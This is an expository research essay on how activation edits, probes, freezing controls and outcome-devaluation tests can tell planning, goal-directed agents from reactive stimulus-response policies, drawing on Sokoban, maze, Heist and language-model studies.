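The assumption that forks are independent can easily fail. Suppose the baseline gets every fork right in 70% of mazes, because their layouts suit it, and guesses in the other 30%. It is still right at 85% of forks overall, but it completes 71% of the five-fork mazes instead of the 44% expected under independence. The planner is then only 1.09 times as likely as the baseline to succeed. Tamar and colleagues' results also showed that accuracy on single moves can be a poor guide to completed routes. The experimenter should therefore measure how often the baseline completes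 whole routes on the edited mazes, and use the multiplied figure only for planning the experiment.

### Edits that vanish and edits that steer

A detour takes many moves, but a single edit lasts for only one of them if the agent sees the real maze again at every step. In the small maze, a planner that represents x as closed moves west from A to J. The next picture shows x open, so the planner turns back, because the route east takes four moves and the northern path takes eight. The planner has responded correctly both times, but the experimenter would record a failed detour.

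Repeating the edit at every step solves this problem, but it can mean that the experimenter, not the agent, plans the detour. Beckmann and colleagues set their model's compass to a chosen direction before each move, for up to 12 moves, and the taxi travelled in that direction with a median error of 18 degrees. With such an edit, an experimenter could take an agent through the whole detour in the small maze by setting the direction to west, then north twice, then east, and so on.

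A repeated edit should therefore describe the maze and never the next move. The experimenter decides its content before the run and keeps it the same wherever the agent goes. "The way at x is closed" does not specify which branch to take at J, so the agent has to work that out from the rest of its map. As a further check, the experimenter can use the same edit in mazes where different ways are open, so that the correct branch changes.

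Even then, the agent may choose each step separately without planning a whole route, and a repeated edit can't show whether it worked out the detour at the start. To test this, one could use an agent with memory, make the edit once, and then withhold the picture of the maze. Models that receive the maze as text suit this test because the connections appear only once, before the first move, and an edit to them can stay in place for the whole path.

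Editing the agent's own position needs more care, because the model may also store earlier positions. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues could read their taxi model's current position correctly 99.8% of the time. This fell to 60% when they erased all the stored past positions except the latest, and rose to 92% when they kept the last six. If only the latest position is edited, the older ones will conflict with it, and the agent may revert to its real location partway through the detour.

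## Following the edit from the map to the action

Even a long detour tests only the moves an agent makes. An experimenter who can edit activations can also record how the edit changes the rest of the network. The stable-goal and stimulus-response explanations predict different changes.

When the passage at x in the detour maze is closed, the edited feature in a reactive policy should lead to a move by a short path through the network. "x is closed" makes west more likely than east, and the network doesn't need to represent the northern route. If the agent is a planner, the edit should first change a represented route, including squares that the agent won't reach for several moves. More computation should improve that route. If the experimenter stops the route from changing, the agent should go east as before.

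A planner and a stimulus-response mapping would both need late channels that signal a direction, like those in the maze network, so finding such channels doesn't favor either explanation. Distinguishing them requires testing whether the network represents later parts of the route and whether those representations affect the first move.

### Reading a route from a Sokoban agent

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. The network has three layers with memory, each an 8-by-8 grid with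 32 activations per square. Before every move, it runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on each square's activations. One predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the puzzle, and adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely improved their predictions. The network therefore stores information about its future moves at the matching places in its grid.

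The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional wrong or missing arrow. These paths resemble a plan, though a reactive policy could produce similar ones by computing a response for every square at once and laying the responses out on a grid.

Predicting an agent's future from its activations is usually weak evidence that it plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to find food and water in large simulated arenas. They could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, and took this as a sign of planning. But they didn't edit the predicted positions to see whether the agent would go elsewhere, and the predictions fell to chance in agents that had not also learned to report their current position. An agent that keeps track of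 where it is and walks in regular loops has a predictable future whether or not it plans. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) later acknowledged that an agent walking towards food could be planning, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic, and that it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone.

### Extra time before the first move

The order in which the arrows appear is more informative. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went on. In example levels, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Some early paths ran through corridors where the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and the network later replaced them with longer paths that worked.

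They also built levels with a trap. One box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half of 80 such levels without first standing still. To solve half of them, it needed to stand still for two steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the longest corridors, the arrows extended backwards from the far end. When they reached the entrance, the arrow for the first push changed, and the agent moved the near box out of the way instead. Since the agent was standing still, the represented route must have changed before the move did.

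The agent also delays on its own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The represented plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and it improved faster during circles than at comparable times outside them (0.96 against 0.60 percentage points of probe accuracy per step). Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels.

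These results count against a mapping that reaches its answer in one pass. They are weaker evidence against a reactive policy that works by repeated local steps, such as dead-end filling, which also takes longer in longer corridors. Taufeeque and colleagues found no relation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. The network therefore doesn't seem to use its extra time for a search of that kind.

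Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million moves of training. Versions with more accurate arrows gained more from extra time. We would expect this if the agent used the time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weak evidence that it did.

### Pushing the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they affect behaviour. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In one type of level, the agent has to walk to the boxes by one of the routes, and in the other it has to push a box along one of them. They made 25 levels of each type and turned these into 200 with rotations and reflections.

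A trained probe has one set of 32 weights for each possible answer. Adding the weights for "up" to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing "up" there. Bush and colleagues combined two such changes in each edit. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to every square of the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, but only until the agent or the box had made that first move. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

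As a control, they made the same edits with weights from untrained, randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows the percentage of successful edits, averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
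| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Without the random probes as a control, a success rate of 30% might look like a modest effect of the plan, but random edits of the same size can achieve as much. For the agent's route at the third layer, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The edits to the box's route at the third layer succeeded less often but are more convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

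The success rates also depend on the levels. Taufeeque and colleagues criticised the use of simple handmade levels and tested similar edits in about 24,000 situations from hard standard levels. Their edits to a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases, and their edits to the agent's direction in 7.1%. When they counted a case as successful if any alternative direction worked, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.

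Many of the failed box edits would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. The network may have rejected those pushes because of their consequences, as a planner should. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square, and they suggest the edits may have failed because they conflicted with activations elsewhere that still described the old plan. When the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

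Evidence from interventions is also harder to produce than evidence from probes. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans. Without being given Bush and colleagues' results, the teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did better with probes than with interventions, and didn't discover that the planned paths grow from both ends. This is only a partial replication, since the 2025 paper may have been in the underlying models' training data.

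### A response or a route?

The main objection to the edits is that the probes read the agent's responses, not the state of its surroundings. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did there, for example "the agent will step up onto this square". Adding this information to the activations therefore isn't a world-state edit. If the network stores a response for each square, changing that response should change the behaviour even if the agent doesn't work out any consequences.

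One reply is that the edit specified only the first move of the long route, and the network filled in the correct arrows for the many squares that followed. An edit that simply replaced one response with another would not have produced those later arrows.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the experimenters also marked the whole short route as "never" at every step, so once the agent had entered the long route, it had little reason to turn back. Without these marks the edits worked less often, especially for the agent's own route. The published pictures of the new arrows show the plan after four steps, when the agent may already have been on its way, so they don't establish that the rest of the route changed before the first move.

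Tests on the trap levels provide a better reply. Bush and colleagues tested edits on 200 of these levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. In one version, they added only the information that the agent would later step into the corridor entrance, leaving the arrows for the near box unchanged. With this edit at the second layer, the agent solved most of the levels, which requires first pushing the near box out of the way. Adding a later step to the agent's representation therefore changed an earlier move that wasn't part of the edit. A short path from each square's arrow to the move at that square can't explain this, but a learned rule against pushing boxes onto squares the agent will need could.

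The network also forms routes when there is no response to make. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from levels, arrows still connected boxes with targets, though in some levels the arrows later disappeared.

Changing the walls addresses the objection more directly, since a wall is part of the surroundings. In five example levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first step to block the route the agent had planned for a box. In all five, the arrows shifted to another route over the next few steps. In five other examples, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent adopted the new route in three and ignored it in two. Bush and colleagues suggest it may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

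In these examples, the route changes after a wall is changed, which is the right structure. But they are hand-picked pictures without success rates or controls. The experimenters also changed the puzzle itself, not the network's representation of it, so these were not world-state edits.

### How the network extends a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to such an edit by working out how the network from the 2024 study builds its routes. They found that they could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent paths, and many of these represent a single direction. If the channel for pushing a box right is high at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can represent two pushes in different directions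 from the same square at different times.

The filters between these channels extend the paths. A filter for "right" copies activation from each square to the one on its right, which continues a path forwards from a box. Another copies activation in the opposite direction, which continues a path backwards from a target. Weaker filters make a path turn. Because the filters encode where each move leads, they contain part of a transition function, and so part of a world model in the narrow sense.

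At a wall, the network produces negative activation, which stops the path. The same filters can carry this activation back along the path, which erases the path and lets another grow from an earlier turning point. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 level where a path had run into a wall. When they made the negative activation at the wall positive, the path no longer retreated, and the network drew a route straight through the wall.

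They repeated the edit at points in 512 levels where a path had weakened sharply next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later steps, and in 48.9% in the channels for the next few steps. The second figure is lower partly because negative activation in those channels has other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

This Sokoban experiment is the closest to a world-state edit, because it removes an obstacle's effect and the represented route changes as a result. But the negative activation belongs to the path channels, so the edit changes how a wall affects a path and may not change the network's general representation of the wall. The success rates also count changes in the represented path, not in the agent's moves.

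The mechanism also predicts failures on long routes. A path weakens as it gets longer, like the signal in Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats, and the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This supports the account of the mechanism, because there would be little reason to expect such an improvement if the relevant weights had been misidentified.

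Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the planned path becomes an action. The network copies a box's planned path into channels for the agent's own movement. Four other channels pick out the agent's next move, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the final layers read it. Editing these last four channels changed the next action as intended in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the channels that represent box paths and 53.2% for those that represent the agent's path.

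The edits therefore worked best where the network had already selected the next move. An experimenter who searches for the feature with the strongest control over behaviour may find one that only stores that move. A near-perfect success rate is then evidence that few steps separate the feature from the action, but not that the network plans.

### A race between paths

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best. They found strong evidence that this network has plans, but found no representation of a plan's value and no mechanism for comparing plans. They concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search.

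The later study found a mechanism for choosing between paths. When paths in different directions compete at a square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The network seems to choose whichever path connects first, without comparing lengths. It usually chooses the shorter route because a shorter path takes less time to draw. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with both paths drawn except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares of the longer path undrawn and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter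 one.

This doesn't rule out that the network plans. Breadth-first search, a textbook planning method, also finds the shortest route without comparing finished ones. It explores every direction one step at a time and stops when it reaches the target. The Sokoban network similarly works out where moves lead and checks whether they connect a box with a target. That makes it a limited planner with a crude method of comparison. The 2025 study goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal optimisation. But it also reports that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can make the network switch plans for no apparent reason.

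In this race, a route the network has already formed has a head start over a new one, which may be why the agent ignored two of the five removed walls. An edit that opens a shortcut could therefore fail to reroute an agent even if it plans. Experimenters can avoid this by making the edit before the network has formed a route, or by closing the existing route instead.

### Blocking the route

If the represented route produces the rerouting, preventing the route from changing should prevent the rerouting. The Sokoban studies support a more general claim, that the network needs its stored paths to solve levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, since erasing a random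 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. These results don't show that a particular edit changes the action through the stored paths.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of language models, provides a suitable control. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to take the later word into account to choose "an" over "a". They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. When the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying random active features did not improve the choice.

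The boosted features could still have acted directly on the output. The feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, just as a feature for a target up and to the right might directly raise the probability of going up. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same features while freezing all the others at their original values, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. The effect became much weaker, and boosting now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, including some that promote the word "an".

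This control rules out a direct connection but not a reactive policy with an extra step. A model could learn to activate "say an" in response to "accountant", and to produce "an" in response to "say an", without working out any consequences. Hanna and Ameisen count the behaviour as simple planning because the representation of a later word affects the word before it. This requirement is weaker than the definition of a planner used for mazes.

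Their results on rhyme show what may be missing, namely earlier steps that prepare for the new outcome. They gave the models the first line of a couplet and edited the features for its rhyme. The largest model then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, but the changes didn't help the model reach it. With the edit in place, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones.

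In the detour maze, an experimenter could combine the freezing control with a world-state edit. They would close x in the agent's map, record which route features change, and then repeat the edit while holding those features at their old values. If the agent now goes east again, the rerouting depends on those features. Copying the new route features into a run with x open should send the agent west. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen features would show whether the freeze merely disrupts the network.

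Freezing the channels that store the next move would stop the rerouting in any network, whether or not it plans, so the experimenter should freeze only the later part of the route, such as the squares north of J, and leave everything near the agent free to change. A simple reactive policy should still turn west, because its first move doesn't depend on a represented route beyond J, but a planner that works backwards from the target should lose the detour. If the agent turns west anyway, it may hold a second copy of the route elsewhere or have switched to the southern route. The experimenter should check for both before concluding that the agent doesn't plan.

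## Testing whether the goal stays the same

If freezing the far part of a represented route removes the detour, the agent probably plans. But the route shows only where the agent is heading in that maze. In the planner's equation for $V^*$, the reward $R(s)$ is separate from the world model, and it may also depend on the circumstances. Imagine a planner that assigns reward to the cheese in small mazes and to the top-right corner in large ones. It would find the right detour after every wall edit, and an experimenter who used only small mazes would conclude that its goal is always the cheese. (The maze network's switches between cheese and corner would fit such a planner, though they would also fit a reactive policy.)

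Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be the way goals combine with new knowledge about the world. On this view, the goal has to stay the same while the knowledge changes. An experimenter can check this by changing the layout around a fixed target, separating two targets that training kept together, or making the outcome worthless while leaving its cues in place.

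### Keeping the target and changing the layout

The experimenter names the supposed goal in advance, then changes the walls, the starting square and anything else that shouldn't matter, such as the size of the maze. An agent with that goal should keep reaching the same outcome by different routes. The changes should include whatever could plausibly make the agent switch goals. For example, testing the imaginary planner above in one large maze would reveal its switch, but testing it in a hundred small mazes with different walls would not.

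An agent's failure to reach the target counts against the goal only if the agent could have reached it. To check this, the experimenter can replace the target with an object the agent reliably seeks, keeping the square and layout the same. If the agent reaches that object but not the target, it can find the way, and the difference must lie in how it responds to the two objects.

A reactive policy that turns towards the target can also pass this test. If something else appeared with the target in every layout, the agent may be pursuing that instead.

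### Separating targets that training kept together

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the corner of a maze, and it learned to seek the corner instead. Changing only the walls would not have revealed this, because the cheese and the corner would still have been in the same place. A world-state edit can separate two such targets by moving one in the agent's map and leaving the other where it was.

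*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) applies this design to language models. The models first saw examples of a user's choices in which a value always coincided with a style. For instance, the user always chose formal answers that expressed universalism over informal answers that expressed justice. Test questions then separated the value from the style. The nine models followed the value less often than chance, even with explicit instructions to follow it. The benchmark measures what a model infers about a user rather than what the model pursues, but it shows that examples in which two features always coincide reveal little about which one a system has picked up.

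A single test that puts two possible goals in conflict shows only which one the agent pursues in that situation. The maze network was more likely to seek nearby cheese, so the experimenter should vary the distances before concluding that an agent prefers one target. If the agent goes to neither target, it may be pursuing something else that coincided with both in training, such as the square furthest from the start.

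### Making the outcome worthless

An agent could seek the cheese in every layout, and prefer it to the corner, only because training tied its movements to the sight of cheese. To test for this, the experimenter can make the cheese worthless without changing how it looks. This method is called outcome devaluation, and psychologists developed it with levers instead of mazes. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that it is hard to control which stimuli an animal meets as it moves through space, and that an animal in a maze may simply approach things it associates with reward.

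In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received another kind of food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

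The rats with an aversion to the free food controlled for the treatment's general effects, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats also received no food during the lever test. If pressing had produced the now unpleasant food, the food could have punished pressing, and even a pure stimulus-response learner would have slowed down. To slow down without the food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is unpleasant.

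Dickinson and colleagues also found that, after long training, rats kept pressing a lever for devalued food, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. This finding became the standard evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

Later work suggests that the amount of practice is a poor guide to whether behavior has become a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone. Devaluation still reduced their pressing after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when food is available throughout the session. Habit formation depended on predictability, occurring when every tone brought food but not when only half did. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings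 could also restore goal-directed pressing. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol remained sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.

The evidence for the effect of long training is weaker still in people. De Wit and colleagues failed in all five attempts to produce habits this way. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) compared one day of training with three days in 107 people, then turned one of two monetary rewards into a loss. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change. About a third of the participants adjusted their behaviour only a little, which looks like habit, but they also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other participants did. Some had apparently misunderstood the instructions and were still trying to earn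 that outcome.

An experimenter can make the same mistake with a network. If an agent keeps pursuing a target after a devaluation edit, the experimenter has to confirm that the agent now represents the target as worthless before calling the pursuit a habit.

### The matching edit in a network

The equivalent edit would lower the represented value of the cheese without changing its represented location, the walls or the picture. If the agent stops heading for the cheese from its first move after the edit, its choice depends on the cheese's value. If the edit did change the value but the agent still walks to the cheese as before, habit is the better explanation.

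The maze network is a poor subject for this test. Cheese always earned the same reward in training, so training didn't require the network to represent the cheese's value separately, and its tendency to seek cheese may exist only in its weights. Subtracting the cheese vector can't replace the test, because it hides the cheese from the network instead of changing its value. A better subject would be an agent trained with several outcomes whose values change, such as food and water, and with a signal for which of them currently earns a reward.

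But such training could also teach the agent "food to the left and food valuable, so go left" as one more stimulus-response mapping. An edit to the value would then change its response in the same way as an edit to the location. Adams and Dickinson's rats could not have learned such a mapping, because they had never pressed the lever while averse to its food. The designer should therefore avoid combining worthless food with the test setting during training, for example by making food worthless in some open rooms but never in a maze. The agent would learn to represent worthless food, but the maze test would still be new to it.

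In a simulation with an explicit reward, devaluing an outcome requires changing only one number. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* devalues food by changing its reward from 1 to −1. A trained network may have no such number, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent edit on one.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, came closest to testing whether the goal stays the same. They studied language models that moved through 5-by-5 grids and could see only the neighbouring squares. A linear probe could read from the activations which move led to the goal fastest on the map revealed so far. Luo and colleagues then compared activations for matched observations in which a square was either blocked or free, to learn how the activations change when the values of the moves change. Adding such changes shifted the models'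 preferences towards the move the probe indicated, more consistently than pushing the activations along the probe's direction. The edit makes one move look better than another, but it does not change the value of the goal square. It also acts close to the choice itself, so a reactive policy could respond to it too.

Other work is further from devaluation. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that setting a small group of reward-predicting neurons to zero made a model worse at reasoning. This disrupts the model generally rather than making one particular outcome worthless. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes steering a language model along a reward-like direction after each move in a maze, positively for gold and negatively for mould, and later swapping the signs. The swap would change an outcome's value without any text describing the change. However, the model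 would receive the new value straight after its own moves, which Adams and Dickinson avoided by withholding the food.

An experimenter could also tell a language model that the outcome is now worthless. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) warn that a language model can produce an expected response by extrapolating from its training text. They are writing about psychiatric states, but the same problem arises here. The training text includes many descriptions of people who stop seeking things that have lost their value, and the model can continue that pattern whether or not it had a goal of its own.

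### A language model with its goal in the prompt

Arghal and colleagues presented an unusually broad set of goal tests on a single agent at ICML 2026. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights. It received each grid as text and chose one move at a time, with instructions to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes without loops.

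Arghal and colleagues first changed the layout of 300 grids while keeping the difficulty constant. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the success rate or the share of optimal moves (the smallest p-value was 0.179). A strong habit of moving up or right would have shown up in the rotated grids. But a reactive policy that compares the positions of the agent and G would also pass this test.

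In a further test with keys, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs where a locked door blocked the way. The prompt had already explained what keys and doors do, and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door blocks its path. So the result shows that the model can carry out an intermediate step, but not that it discovered the need for one.

The agent's behaviour in grids with a key but no door was harder to explain by its instructions alone. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. Fewer than 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the 75% figure is based on few moves. A random move on an open grid would also bring an agent closer to any given square about half the time. In other grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked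 up that key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

To see whether the model's mistakes came from a faulty internal map, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the activations just before the model started its written reasoning. A small neural network probe labelled about 70 to 75% of squares correctly, depending on grid size. Linear probes did much worse. The decoded maps were blurred. On 15-by-15 grids, the probe labelled 87% of goal squares correctly, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as the goal were the goal. Most of the others were near it.

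For each decoded map, the researchers took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal and calculated the best moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that inaccurate maps, rather than the lack of a goal, explain a substantial part of the failures.

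Other results from the study make this less certain. About 87% of the moves were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid predicts the model's behaviour better than the decoded map does. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the true grid at the smallest size and 61% at the largest. The model therefore seems to use better information than the probe recovers, and some of the 57.9% may be chance matches between the probe's errors and the model's. In mazes without loops, where only one move is right, the 57.9% figure fell to 37.4%. Comparing the same wrong moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how many matches to expect by chance.

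Arghal and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of 7-by-7 grids with no optimal move in common. Patching one layer at a time didn't change the model's action at any layer they tried. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the text of the grid or at the last position before the action. When both grids called for the same move, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure doesn't simply disrupt the model.

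A successful edit to all layers at once is weak evidence of a goal. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to giving the model the other grid to read. Replacing them just before the action also copies any move the model has already chosen for the other grid. Editing only the represented goal would be more informative, but the single-layer results suggest that the model spreads this information over many layers.

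The experiments support the limited claim that GPT-OSS-20B applies a stated goal across many layouts, though keys distract it somewhat. The prompt repeats the goal before every move, so the stability may come from the prompt. The experiments don't show whether the model would keep any goal if the instruction were removed, or whether training gave it one.

### How an agent with several targets picks one

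In Heist, a game with a fixed order of keys, the agent learned its targets through training. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on ordinary levels, then built a cross-shaped maze that had no locks and held either one key or the gem in each arm. The keys were now useless and the agent could walk straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

This is close to a devaluation test, because the keys became useless but looked the same. The result fits a learned sequence of targets better than a single goal of reaching the gem. But keys come with locks in ordinary levels, so the agent may have learned that any key it sees is necessary.

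The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, with different strengths. The researchers had expected separate channels for each target, like the cheese channels in the maze network. Activations in the shared channels are strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each item. Their overall level therefore tracks how much of the game remains, and the network seems to use it to select the target. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The agent still found its way through the maze in most runs.

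These offsets push the network into states it doesn't normally reach. A gentler edit, setting activations to zero in three of the arms, gave clearer results. The agent went into the remaining arm every time, and when the researchers shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms whatever they contained. The activations therefore mark places to visit, not particular objects. This makes it difficult to move only the green key in the agent's map, which a test to distinguish the agent's belief from its destination would require.

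In Heist, an experimenter could also easily mistake a temporary target for a goal. An edit early in a level would redirect the agent to a new key, and the agent would navigate there competently. But the edit would have changed only the agent's current destination, which the network replaces several times before the level ends.

### One goal with imperfect beliefs, or several triggers

GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key and the Heist agent's preference for the blue key have the same two possible explanations. Each agent may have a single goal and wrongly represent the key as necessary for it, or the key may be one of several triggers that each draw the agent directly.

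To tell a false belief from a stimulus-response trigger, the experimenter must first measure the belief independently of the move it is meant to explain, and then correct it. If GPT-OSS-20B goes to the key because it represents a door that isn't there, removing the door from its representation should stop the detour. If it still goes to the key, a trigger is more likely.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B in their partly hidden grids. In 37.5% of the states they evaluated, the model chose a worse move even though the probe identified the best one from its activations. The reverse happened in 0.1%. The probe may have computed the ranking from map information that the model never used to rank the moves itself. But a false map can't fully explain these errors, because the activations contained enough information to pick the best move. The errors don't establish a stimulus-response mapping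 either, since the model may fail to use what it represents.

An agent can have several targets and still be a planner, as long as it plans for them together. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can collect a large cheese and a small blue one, or the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two behaviours could send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. A rat with the combined goal would collect all three. An agent whose triggers add up their separate pushes, as the maze network's final layers may do, should take the straight path, so this kind of layout could distinguish it from a planner with a combined goal.

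The Heist result currently favours several triggers, while GPT-OSS-20B looks more like an agent with one stated goal and an occasional competing attraction. Devaluing the gem in a Heist level with all its locks in place would be a stronger test. If the keys matter only as a means to the gem, the agent should stop collecting them once it represents the gem as worthless, but if each key is a trigger, it should keep collecting them. A false belief that the gem requires every key couldn't explain continued collecting, because the agent would no longer have a reason to reach the gem. This test probably wouldn't work on the existing Heist network, since the gem was always worth the same in training. It would require a new network that had learned to represent a gem as worthless.

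## What stays undecided when every edit is passed

Suppose a trained agent passes every test so far. It takes long detours in layouts unlike any in its training, its represented route changes before its first move, and it stops heading for the cheese once it represents the cheese as worthless. A shallow reactive baseline fails nearly all of these tests. Few people would call this agent a simple stimulus-response mapping, but even a complete record of its behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it.

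### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for an observer who wants to infer what people want from what they do. They define a "planner" as any function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The observer knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a planner and a reward function with $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, such a planner exists. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

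In the six-square maze, take an agent that turns right at S when the way between A and G1 closes. At least four pairs describe it:

- A good planner has a reward of 1 at G1 and works out the route through B and C.
- An indifferent planner has a reward of 0 everywhere, ignores it and produces the same moves anyway.
- A greedy chooser gets a reward of 1 for whatever move the agent actually makes in each situation, and always takes the move with the highest immediate reward.
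- A perverse planner has a reward of −1 at G1 and makes the moves that would be best for the opposite reward.

All four make the same moves in every layout, so watching the agent in more mazes can't decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest planner-reward pair doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying a planner to a reward takes little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. The indifferent planner adds only a few lines to that policy, so it comes close to the minimum. The perverse planner is about as simple as the good one, because it differs only by two minus signs. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner either, since it runs about as fast as the policy.

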